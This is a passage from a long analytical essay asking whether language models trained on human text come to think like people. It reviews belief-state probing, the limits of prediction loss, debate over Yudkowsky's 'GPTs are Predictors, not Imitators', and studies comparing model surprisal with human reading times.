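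Another of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match) but poorly matched differences in the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Such distinctions can be useful because two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token may give different probabilities for a later one. This is fairly strong evidence that training on one token at a time can lead a network to represent more than the next token. But the sources had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks used the decoded beliefs.

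Later work makes the finding look less secure. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states until they were within 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) per token of the lowest possible loss. He could decode the ideal beliefs well from these networks, but about equally well from an untrained network of the same design. Decoding them from a list of the last four tokens worked as well or better. Beliefs in his sources depend mostly on recent tokens, and even random weights preserve a good deal of information about those. Decoding a belief from a network is therefore poor evidence that the network learned to compute it. This doesn't overturn the Mess3 result, where the fractal was absent before training.

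Testing whether a network uses a belief requires changing the belief and seeing whether the predictions change accordingly. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, giving ordinary language models symbol sequences from hidden Markov models without further training. Given enough context, the models predicted nearly as well as an ideal predictor. In the early layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the researchers could often read off the ideal belief, but replacing all of a layer's activity at that position failed to steer the prediction. Replacements in later layers did steer it. Of the methods they compared, a weighting of the last few symbols best accounted for the effects, even for sources where a longer memory would have lowered the loss. They conclude that the models approximate ideal inference without carrying it out step by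 step. This is roughly what one would expect if most sources resemble the one in the table above, where a short memory predicts nearly as well as a longer one.

All these experiments used artificial symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by applying hidden nudges to a model called Gemma while it wrote ordinary-looking text. There were eight nudges arranged in a ring, with one active at a time, and every twenty tokens or so the active nudge was replaced by one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new network of 110 million weights on the text. The network's internal activity tracked the ideal belief about the current nudge moderately well, with an R² of 0.49. It identified the nudge 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. A control network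 trained on text where the nudges changed in no particular order reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising each nudge by its effect on the words, and only a little from learning how one nudge led to the next.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar structure in Gemma-2-9B, which was trained on real text with nothing planted in it. He found 13 groups of internal features that might encode a belief, and five of them passed at least one version of his main test. One of the five seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. He calls the evidence preliminary. When he tried to steer the model's writing, groups assembled at random did about as well as most of the real candidates.

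Small networks can clearly represent beliefs about a hidden state, and large ones probably do so in some form when it helps them predict. For now, it is much less clear whether they represent beliefs about a writer's state of mind, and even accurately estimating that a writer is angry is different from being angry.

### When a model can't fit everything

A network that can't reach the lowest possible loss has to make some errors, and the loss penalises some errors more than others. Suppose the data contain only two words, "cat" and "dog", equally often. A very limited model has to choose each of the three letters without regard to the other two. To minimise its loss, it should give "c" and "d" equal chances in first place, "a" and "o" in second, and "t" and "g" in third. It then writes "cat" or "dog" only a quarter of the time. The rest of its output is "cot", "dag" and other strings that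 never occur in the data. Its loss is 3 bits per word, while the lowest possible loss, the entropy of the data, is 1 bit. If it always wrote "cat", its output would look much better, but its loss would be infinite, because it would give "dog" no probability.

Adversarial training rewards different things. It trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's samples from real ones. Suppose a perfect judge sees one word at a time from the example above, and each word is equally likely to be real or generated. Against the model that mixes up letters, the judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time, because most of the fakes are obvious. Against a model that only ever writes "cat", it is right 75 per cent of the time, so adversarial training favours this model even though it ignores half the data. The judge penalises a model for writing things that people wouldn't, whereas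 the prediction loss penalises it for missing anything that people really write.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* draws the same contrast using hashes. To get past a judge that can compute hashes, a generator only has to produce matching pairs of plaintext and hash. An adversarial generator also starts from random numbers, so it can use them to pick the plaintext first and then hash it.

A base model therefore has to allow for every kind of writer in its training data, including those it predicts badly. Where it can't tell writers apart, it may produce a blend that no single person would write. Later training pushes the model toward less variety. When developers reward it for good answers, they grade only the answers it gave, so it isn't directly penalized for dropping a style or method it rarely used. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems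 that Verma's model could solve.

Networks also simplify when they have spare capacity. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on a source made of five independent parts. Tracking the parts jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. The networks settled at about 11, even those with room for all 242. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded only later, if at all. So what a network learns depends partly on what its design makes easy to learn, which the formula for the loss doesn't include.

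### Equal loss from different machinery

Several programs could predict the two-state source perfectly or almost perfectly. One could count the number n of ones since the last 0 and calculate n/(2(n+1)). Another could keep the two weights and update them after each symbol, without counting. A third could store the first 60 answers in a table, since a run of more than 60 ones would almost certainly not occur in a trillion symbols. Any differences between their losses would be too small to measure, so nobody could tell the programs apart by their losses.

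The same has happened with a real network. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it would perfectly predict the source whose third bit depends on the first two. According to Shai and colleagues, the belief states appear as simple weighted sums in networks trained on the task, but not in this one. Perfect prediction also doesn't identify the source, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same output.

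A low loss is still evidence about what happens inside a network. Two pasts that require different predictions must lead to different results somewhere in the calculation, so every perfect predictor must draw the same distinctions between pasts. For a network that reads text once and carries a fixed-size memory forward, Shai and colleagues point to a proof that this memory must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The case is weaker for a transformer, because it can look back at the earlier text. In either kind of network, the distinctions are those an ideal reader would draw, which may be quite different from the writer's. This argument doesn't determine the order of the steps, so whether a network meets the fourth criterion, the same causal organisation, remains open.

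The loss is also a weak guide to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the formula multiplies every term by P(x). A situation that never arises in the data therefore adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model would do in it.

### Running without corrections

One-step prediction means predicting the next item from the true earlier items, as in teacher forcing. In open-loop simulation, a model runs on its own outputs, with no true data to correct it. A perfect predictor would do equally well at both, but a very good one may do worse in simulation because its own mistakes can lead it into situations that never came up in training.

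Suppose a network has learned the two-state source almost perfectly, but after a 0 it gives a probability of 0.01 to a second 0, which the source never produces. This error adds −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits to its loss after each 0, or less than 0.004 bits per symbol on average. When the network runs on its own output, it will write "00" about once every 400 symbols. Training did not determine what it does next. It might carry on as if it had written a single 0, or it might write 0 for ever. Either way, its loss would be exactly the same on any amount of data from the source.

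The problem also arises inside networks. Some recent language models feed their internal state back into themselves for several steps before they write anything. Hong proves that such a model can predict the next token as well as possible while the error in its internal state grows in proportion to the number of steps. This happens when part of the state has no effect on the next token and drifts at random. In one of his numerical examples, a quantity keeps nine tenths of its value at each step and gains some random noise. The best possible one-step prediction has an average squared error of 1. Repeating that prediction without corrections gives an error of 4.29 after eight steps and 5.08 after sixteen, before levelling off near 5.26. If the quantity keeps its whole value instead, the error reaches 8 after eight steps and keeps rising. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*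 (2026) likewise points out that rewarding good compression of the next token does not penalize errors that build up when a model runs open-loop.

Some of this growth wouldn't matter in a simulation of a person, because the simulation can follow any path that the person might have taken. But a one-step score can't distinguish harmless divergence from a simulation that no longer resembles anyone. Researchers have met this difficulty with Centaur, a language model that learned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Anyone who plans to use a model as a stand-in for people should therefore let it run on its own for as long as the real task would last, and compare whole runs with human ones.

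Reinforcement learning, unlike the prediction loss, grades a model on text that the model wrote itself. The model can therefore learn to notice a mistake and recover from it, though not necessarily as a person would.

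## Weighing whether predicting people leads a model to think like them

Many different methods can reach the same prediction loss, so we can't tell from the formula which one a network will learn, though some may be far more likely than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks a network is unlikely to learn to predict people by thinking as they do. He gave his reasons in a post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Its critics mostly accepted the first half but rejected the second.

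Yudkowsky was answering people who held that a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. His argument has five steps:

1. Developers train a language model to give as much probability as possible to whatever comes next in text from the internet.
2. Some of that text is harder to predict than it was to write.
3. So training keeps rewarding better prediction even after a model has every ability the writers had.
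4. That makes the model's task different from the task of being a human, and harder.
5. It would be surprising, then, if a model ended up thinking the way humans do.

Lists of hashes, experimental results, news stories and even nonsense can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose somebody is making up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, because any sounds would do. Now imagine a mind that has read everything the speaker ever posted and, after hearing the first three words, gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits, against 16.6 bits for a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 possible made-up words. Such a mind could imitate the speaker, but nobody would infer from this that it was only as clever as the speaker.

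### No ceiling at human ability

The argument is sound through the third step, and nearly everyone who replied to Yudkowsky said so. One commenter described skilled engineers at Google who had assumed a network trained on the internet must level off at human intelligence, but changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

Another commenter was less sure, and gave chess as an example. A model trained only on records of human games would learn to play as humans play, and Stockfish, a program built to win, would crush it. That is probably right if the records contain nothing but moves. But some records name the winner before the first move, and a model that predicts those well has to predict winning play after "White won". It could in principle play better than anyone in its data. (It would also learn to expect blunders from Black, which wouldn't help it much against Stockfish.)

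As with the hashes, training may reward an ability that no network ever acquires. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, who wrote the most detailed reply to the post, compares this to people trying to predict lottery numbers. They would gain a great deal by succeeding, but thinking about a mind that could succeed tells us almost nothing about the people who try. Another analogy from the discussion is a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who wins a third of the time, as random play would, has made no progress on the cipher. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that part of text prediction is hard, but not how much of that part any real model has mastered.

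### From a harder task to a different mind

Kulveit mainly objects to the claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. He thinks it compares things of different types, since being a human isn't a task with a score. One could score a person by how well their brain predicts its next sensory input, which many neuroscientists think is a large part of what brains do. But that task, like predicting text, has no limit on how difficult it can get. For example, a friend of Kulveit's worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. To predict what would appear on the screen, the friend needed a good model of vast numbers of particle collisions and of the detectors that recorded them.

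One could instead compare the levels that people and models reach. By that measure neither is better, because a person and GPT-4 would each fail to match the other's level at the other's task. Kulveit notes that his phone can remember a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, which doesn't make the phone the greater mind.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the narrower claim that being an actual human isn't enough to do the model's task. That is true, but a commenter defending him pointed out that it is also true of playing chess or calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the reading he intended. People who spend thirty years on chess still think like people, so the difficulty of text prediction can't support his last step by itself.

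A model might come to think differently from people if its training task differs from theirs in kind, and not only in difficulty. A reader who later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* asked why it should matter whether the task is harder, if the point is that it leads to different thinking. Kulveit also looks for the answer in how people and GPTs differ, both in what they have to predict and in the limits they work under. GPT-4 had to cover the writing of all humanity. He compares this to recommending products to a hundred million customers. Amazon's software does that far better than any person could, although a person who studied one customer closely might do better for that customer. A system built for breadth may well use methods that someone who knows a few dozen people never needs.

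Yudkowsky's argument is best supported by the limits on a network's computation. A writer may spend days on a page or an hour on a rap verse, while the network has to predict each next word in a single pass through its layers. But a verse of 300 tokens gets 300 passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones computed. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that training adjusts the earlier computation to be useful later, so a network might begin computing a rhyme well before the line where it appears.

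But these passes don't form one long sequence of steps. When a network processes text that already exists, each layer can use only what the layer below it computed, at the same position or earlier ones. So no prediction can depend on more consecutive steps than the layers provide, which Yudkowsky guessed was about 200 for GPT-4. A poet who tries a rhyme, dislikes it, rewrites the previous line and tries again may go through thousands of steps. The network can't repeat them, so it has to reach its prediction by a shorter route, perhaps by recognising what finished verses tend to be like.

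This is a good reason to expect a different process, but it comes from the network's design and has little to do with how hard the task is. It also applies less to text that people wrote with little thought, because the network has less thinking to skip. Much of the internet is quick chat, and commenters reminded Yudkowsky that some people can rap without preparation.

### The training task and the trained system

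The same reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim but defending only a modest one. In the title and last line, Yudkowsky makes the bold claim that these models are predictors, but he argues only that their training task is prediction. Someone could accept his argument and still wonder what kind of system the training produces.

Scott Alexander makes a related complaint about people who call models mere next-token predictors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he draws a comparison with evolution and then a closer one with predictive coding, the theory that a brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation and correcting itself. On this view, a child learns addition partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child doesn't think about prediction while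 adding.

Alexander's point weakens the last step of Yudkowsky's argument but gives little reason to expect models to think like people. Two systems that both learn by prediction may learn quite different things if one spends years predicting light, sound and touch through a body it can move, and the other predicts trillions of tokens. Alexander grants that their methods will differ and that some of the differences may be important.

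### Predicting a mistake and making one

Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows somebody well enough to guess which errors they will make. She can act out those errors without being error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that writes a human mistake may have predicted the mistake without making it itself.

A child who never carries will answer 75 for 47 + 38. A model could predict this answer by adding correctly to get 85 and then subtracting ten, or by adding each column as the child does and leaving out the carry. Kulveit argues that when resources are limited, the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process behind it. That is true here, because a model that copies the child doesn't have to work out the carry. Limited resources can therefore push a model towards the human method, even though both methods give the same loss.

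The network also has to predict children who do carry, so it needs both methods and a way to tell from the page which child is writing. The faulty method is therefore one of several the network can use, while the child who doesn't carry has no other.

Suppose instead that a second child knows how to carry but forgets by chance one time in twenty, with nothing on the page to show why. The best prediction gives 85 a probability of 0.95 and 75 a probability of 0.05, with an average loss of 0.29 bits. Sampled at a temperature of 1, this model will produce 75 as often as the child does, although nothing in the model has gone wrong. Predicting the slips better would require knowing what was going on in the child's head at that moment, which Kulveit puts in the same class as predicting the lottery.

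Lowering the temperature separates the two kinds of error. Near zero, the model always writes the likeliest answer, so the second child's slips disappear and the first child's answer of 75 remains. If the errors vanish at low temperature, a match between human and model error rates is weak evidence about process.

How much a network has to emulate people depends on how detailed its predictions must be. Yudkowsky points out that somebody who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't turn part of their mind into flint. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that one can predict things without simulating them, but added that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more closely the predictor's workings must correspond to a simulation. Flint is also a slightly unfair comparison, because people often write down how they reached a conclusion, and a network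 that has to predict their conclusions can learn to copy some of the steps.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on the actress analogy to explain finished assistants. It proposes that predictive training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper recommends thinking about the assistant's psychology in human terms. If this is right, an assistant could behave like a person even in unfamiliar situations while the underlying network worked quite differently. Anyone deploying the assistant would then need to know what makes the network stop simulating that character.

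### Whether training on text distils minds

Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, answers that nobody picks an AI at random from all possible minds. Engineers can train a new network to emulate existing ones without seeing their weights, using many examples of their inputs and outputs. This is called distillation, and Cannell holds that training on the internet is distillation with human minds as the originals. He says this view correctly predicted that language models would share our quirks. His examples from 2023 are that models could write poems and code but struggled to multiply, and that they were susceptible to flattery.

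Max H argues in *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* that current models are not a distillation of human minds, because predicting people's thoughts is only one way to predict their text. Cannell replies that gaps in text's record of thought hardly matter, because a learner with enough data can fill them in, just as a small fraction of the pixels can be enough to reconstruct an image.

The comparison with pixels works only if the missing parts can be inferred from the parts that remain. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, but a finished paragraph may have been drafted in any of many ways. More data won't always help, since even unlimited output from the two-state source fits infinitely many mechanisms. A language model also lacks most of the inputs the writer had. Engineers who distil a network know exactly what inputs it received, whereas a model trained on the farmer's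 diary never receives what the farmer saw of the frost and the field or heard at breakfast.

Distillation trains a network only to copy another system's outputs. If engineers trained a network on sums worked by Column, the program that carries, the network would give Column's answers, but they would still have to look inside it to find out whether it carries.

Cannell's argument is more convincing as a claim about probability. A network trained on human writing is far more likely than a randomly chosen mind to have concepts of promises, grudges and embarrassment, because it would predict novels and emails badly without those concepts. This is a fair answer to the petunia example. It makes it likely that the network shares some concepts with people, but it doesn't show whether the network thinks in the same steps.

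His examples are weaker than they look. Any system with a fixed number of steps will struggle with long multiplication, whatever method it uses. Flattery works on people in the training text, so training rewards a model for predicting that it will work. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that, since everybody makes errors, the useful question is which errors a model makes and in what pattern.

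The forum user faul_sname suggested looking at mistakes that training doesn't reward. A Python interpreter doesn't get tired or lose its place, so a model trained to predict its output isn't rewarded for making a tired person's mistakes. In one of his examples, a session sets a to 3 and b to 5, swaps them, and then evaluates a / b. The right answer is about 1.67, but text-davinci-003 gave 1.0. He thought the error resembled the carelessness of an inattentive person. But a person who had missed the swap would more naturally answer 0.6, so this error doesn't look especially human. He also acknowledged that some model failures at the time were very unlike ours, such as bizarre responses to certain rare strings of characters.

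### Turning what others say into what the model says

When Alice hears Bob say something odd, she may learn to expect it from Bob, but she doesn't start saying it herself. Predicting the sounds she hears is separate from sending commands to her own mouth. When a language model's output is sampled, the probability it assigns to the next word becomes its chance of writing that word. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and thinks nothing in the brain works like it.

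Byrnes argues that people imitate one another because they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, and less likely if somebody you despise does. A base model needs no such motive to imitate people. Elsewhere, he imagines a network trained to predict video of a family at home, with an added internal signal for its own hunger. The network would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video, and would say "I'm hungry" when somebody else would be hungry.

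This limits the parallel that Kulveit and Alexander draw. Even if the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, people don't choose their words by predicting what will be said. One critic replied that the contrast is less sharp than Byrnes makes it, because people also absorb much from what they observe without noticing or deciding to. That seems right about skills and turns of phrase, but it doesn't explain away the hungry network.

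Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky. He says that when a model of 2025 does something competent, the explanation for its particular words is "99%" that humans would write them in similar circumstances. He thinks the model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour it copies. But he adds that a model may generalise in ways no human would, and that much of its training text is fiction or raw data. On his account, a learning process quite unlike ours can produce mostly human-like behaviour. He regards this as a reason to worry less about current models than about future ones that learn mainly from reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, also reject several arguments that a learner trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction.

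Byrnes does expect the likeness to fail in one respect, the way people learn something new. In the discussion of his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but not how Joe gets from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. He says a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and all the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general process of making sense of something new.

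A commenter objected that this describes bad imitation, not a limit on what imitation can achieve. A perfect predictor of Joe's diary would indeed have to predict what he works out next week. But Joe works things out partly because his brain changes as he studies. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it would have to predict his progress using only its notes and the abilities it already has.

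### Christiano's test

In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that a near-perfect predictor would be smart in order to predict people and would have almost no use for copying their reasoning. But models may transform the world long before they predict that well. He asked whether a given model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting the human's own reasoning.

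Christiano proposed comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts a person thinking step by step about the outcome, and the forecast is the conclusion that this imagined person reaches. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for us. He expected each method to do better in some respects, because a model has absorbed a lot about news stories that nobody spells out. Kulveit also expected a mixture, with some methods that the network found for itself because they help it predict people, and others that it picked up because human text contains them.

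Today's reasoning models seem at first to show that predicting people leads a model to copy how they think. These models write out long working before they answer, and they do much better on hard maths and programming problems than when they have to answer at once. The working reads like a person's, with false starts and second thoughts, and developers often begin by training a model to predict examples of written reasoning.

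But the gain has at least one other explanation. Every token a model writes goes back in as input, so writing lets it take far more steps in a row than its layers allow in one pass. Cleo Nardo, whom Max H also quotes, distinguishes the network that computes one set of probabilities from the system formed by running it repeatedly on its own output, and notes that the second can compute far more. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from those extra steps, whether or not a human would take them.

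Reinforcement learning complicates the question further because it rewards right answers however a model reached them. Byrnes thinks it mostly selects among patterns the model already learned from predictive training. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1 per cent for a base model, 1 per cent for a model trained on human feedback, and 30 per cent for one trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Measured in bits, predictive training contributes log₂ 10⁴⁷, or about 156, and later training contributes log₂ 300, or about 8, so prediction accounts for 95 per cent of the total.

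This way of counting overstates what prediction contributes. An untrained network writes gibberish, so most of the 156 bits go toward learning to produce sentences and mathematical notation at all, which is weak evidence about where the ability to find a proof comes from. The last 8 bits matter a lot to somebody using the model, because they raise its success rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly a third. Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning, and Verma's small experiments support the same view. But a commenter replied that reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, so older results may not hold for newer models. Byrnes also says his rule of thumb could stop being true.

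Superhuman results don't show which explanation is right either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a theorem in a line of work that goes back to a 1935 paper by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers had always begun by turning the problem into one about probability, but the model stayed with the original analysis and used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of prime numbers. One comparison was to a chess opening that players had overlooked because it offended their taste. Nobody had written this proof before, so the model wasn't predicting one it had read. But the proof combined known human tools, and developers had also trained the model by reinforcement learning. The proof could reflect a method the network learned from prediction, human-style reasoning taken further than people had taken it, or a habit produced only by reward.

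A cleaner version of Christiano's test would ask a base model, trained on as little machine-written reasoning as possible, to forecast events after its training data end. Researchers could compare its direct forecasts with those it reaches by continuing a transcript of a person thinking aloud. They would also need a third condition in which it writes the same number of irrelevant tokens first, to control for the extra computation. If the forecasts made with human-style reasoning were clearly the most accurate, copying human steps would be improving the model's predictions.

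Even that result would only be about the steps a model writes out, whereas Max H's claim is about the computation that produces each token. A model could follow a human line of argument while choosing every word by a method no person uses.

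## Comparing the expectations and memory of text-trained models with people's

Max H's claim is about the probabilities a model computes for the next token, which psychologists can compare with people's behaviour. Readers slow down at words they didn't expect. If a model processes language as people do, readers should also slow down at words the model gives a low probability.

### How the reading test works

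A word's surprisal is the training loss on that word, −log₂ of the probability the model assigns it given the preceding words. Suppose that after "I purchased a", a model gives "banana" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "cassowary" 1 in 1,000,000. Their surprisals are about 10 and 20 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy proposed in the 2000s, the difficulty of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly two milliseconds of reading time per bit for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At that rate, "cassowary" should take about 20 milliseconds longer to read than "banana".

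Researchers record reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer logs the time between presses. In eye tracking, a device records how long the eyes rest on each word.

Long words take longer to read however predictable they are, so researchers fit two regressions to the times. The baseline uses features such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The full version adds surprisal:

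reading time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + b₃ × surprisal + error

Researchers fit the regression by choosing the values of b that best account for the recorded reading times. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigns to those times, and the language model's score is how much the log-likelihood rises when surprisal is added. Many studies also include how common each word is and how difficult the previous word was, because a difficult word can slow the reading of the next one.

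Because b₃ can take any value, it can compensate for a model whose surprisal is half a typical reader's on every word, but not for one whose surprisal is too low on only some words.

### The fit rises and then falls

For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show both trends on one graph. For models of several sizes at many stages of training, they plotted how well each one predicted the next word against how well it predicted reading times. As next-word prediction improved, reading-time prediction improved up to a point, then got worse.

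The same thing happened with two collections of reading times. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten texts, about 10,000 words in all. The Dundee Corpus contains eye-tracking records from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials, about 51,500 words.

The analysis repeats one from *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), which used the eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Their developers trained them all on the same text in the same order and saved copies along the way, so Oh and Schuler could separate the effect of size from that of training. Most of the models fitted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse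 it fitted.

By the age of 12, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, according to Oh and Linzen. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Even the best-fitting Pythia models were trained on more than ten times as many words as the child encounters.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that the decline isn't caused by the larger models having already seen the test passages. The decline is roughly what one should expect from the prediction loss, because text records what writers wrote but not what readers expected. Somebody who writes that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo already knows it, and a model lowers its loss by knowing it too, whether or not most readers do.

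These studies used base models, so reinforcement learning doesn't complicate the results. But the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has shown that the curve keeps falling for the newest ones.

### Knowing and remembering too much

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to superhuman memory, both long-term memory of the training text and short-term memory of the passage being read.

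The evidence on long-term memory comes mainly from proper names. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, an earlier study of 17 models from three families, Oh and Schuler (2022) looked for the words whose reading times larger models predicted worst. Names stood out, followed by other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model has very low surprisal for "Presley", while people tend to take longer to read a name than a common noun such as "singer".

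An invented example shows why this spoils the regression. Suppose readers spend an extra 12 milliseconds on a name and 6 on the word "must". A small model with surprisals of 6 and 3 bits fits both perfectly at 2 milliseconds per bit. A large model has surprisals of 2 and 2.5 bits, so the same rate predicts only 4 and 5 milliseconds. Raising the rate to 3 milliseconds per bit predicts 6 and 7.5, which is still too low for the name and now too high for "must". Oh and Schuler found both errors in their data. The predicted times were too short for names and too long for words such as "must" and "and".

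Oh and Linzen describe a study in which some extra training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict the reading times of people who knew those subjects, but too much of it made the predictions worse again.

Short-term memory matters most when a passage repeats. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people short stretches of spoken stories two to four times in a row and regularly asked them to type the next word. On the first showing of one passage, GPT-2 tended to be right on the same words as people, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third, because people improved a little and GPT-2 became almost perfect.

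The researchers traced the difference to parts of the network that find the last place a word occurred and copy whatever followed it. They weakened the network's access to distant words, using data from one passage to decide by how much. This moved its performance on the other passages closer to people's, though the fit got slightly worse for the first showing of a passage.

In a sentence with nested clauses, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat did the eating, and they slow down at "ate" more than models' surprisal predicts. People also tend to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because "table" interferes with "keys". Models make this mistake too, but much less often. Oh and Linzen suggest that earlier words interfere with one another less in a transformer because it can look up many of them at once.

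They offer a similar explanation for garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong structure, such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef". Most readers think the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "was", then have to work out that she was fed the lamb. In a large experiment, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than in a version beginning "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal rose by about 4 bits, which predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds at two milliseconds per bit. Perhaps models have enough memory to keep track of both structures, and so aren't misled.

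Timkey and colleagues, including Linzen, tested that idea and found that it explains very little. They used networks that build explicit sentence structures as they read, and limited how many structures each could keep, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping only a few increased the predicted delay. But even when the researchers removed every correct structure, leaving the network with only the wrong reading, the predicted delay was far too small.

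They suspect that readers go back and rebuild the sentence, which takes time that surprisal doesn't measure. If so, readers process the sentence differently from a standard network, which does about the same amount of computation at "was" as at any other word. Surprisal would also be the wrong measure for such sentences, no matter how human-like the model is.

Attempts to give models a weaker memory have had mixed results. Several studies found that models predicted reading times better when they favoured recent words. But Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tested models with several kinds of memory limit on six collections of reading times, and none did significantly better than an ordinary transformer. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that a memory that faded after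 the last few words helped networks learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. These networks were tiny, and most saw only about as much text as a child does, so they may never have developed the superhuman recall that the limits were supposed to remove.

The case for long-term memory therefore looks stronger than the case for short-term memory, at least for ordinary reading. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from newspaper articles and stories, and nobody varied what the readers knew or had to remember. They propose recording how people read sentences about real people and places, then asking those readers whether they already knew the facts.

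### Earlier layers and simpler statistics

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that researchers had been taking surprisal from the wrong part of the model. A model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activity into probabilities. Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the same conversion to earlier layers to estimate roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

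The researchers tried this on 21 models. For self-paced reading of the Natural Stories texts, layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way up the model scored more than three times as high, on average, as those in the top fifth. When they compared each model's best layer, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better.

Choosing the best layer favours large models a little, because they have more layers to choose from, but this doesn't explain the whole result. In many of the larger models, about 80 per cent of the layers beat the best last-layer score of any model in the same family. But larger models still did worse on the Natural Stories texts in one task, where people choose between two possible next words, and on eye tracking in several languages.

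The researchers found that early layers make cruder predictions, similar to those of a bigram model, which counts how often one word follows another. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly reflect such simple statistics. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before the brain has fully worked the previous words into the meaning of the sentence. The Pythia models' predictions fit reading times best at about the stage of training when they most resembled predictions based on counts of short word sequences.

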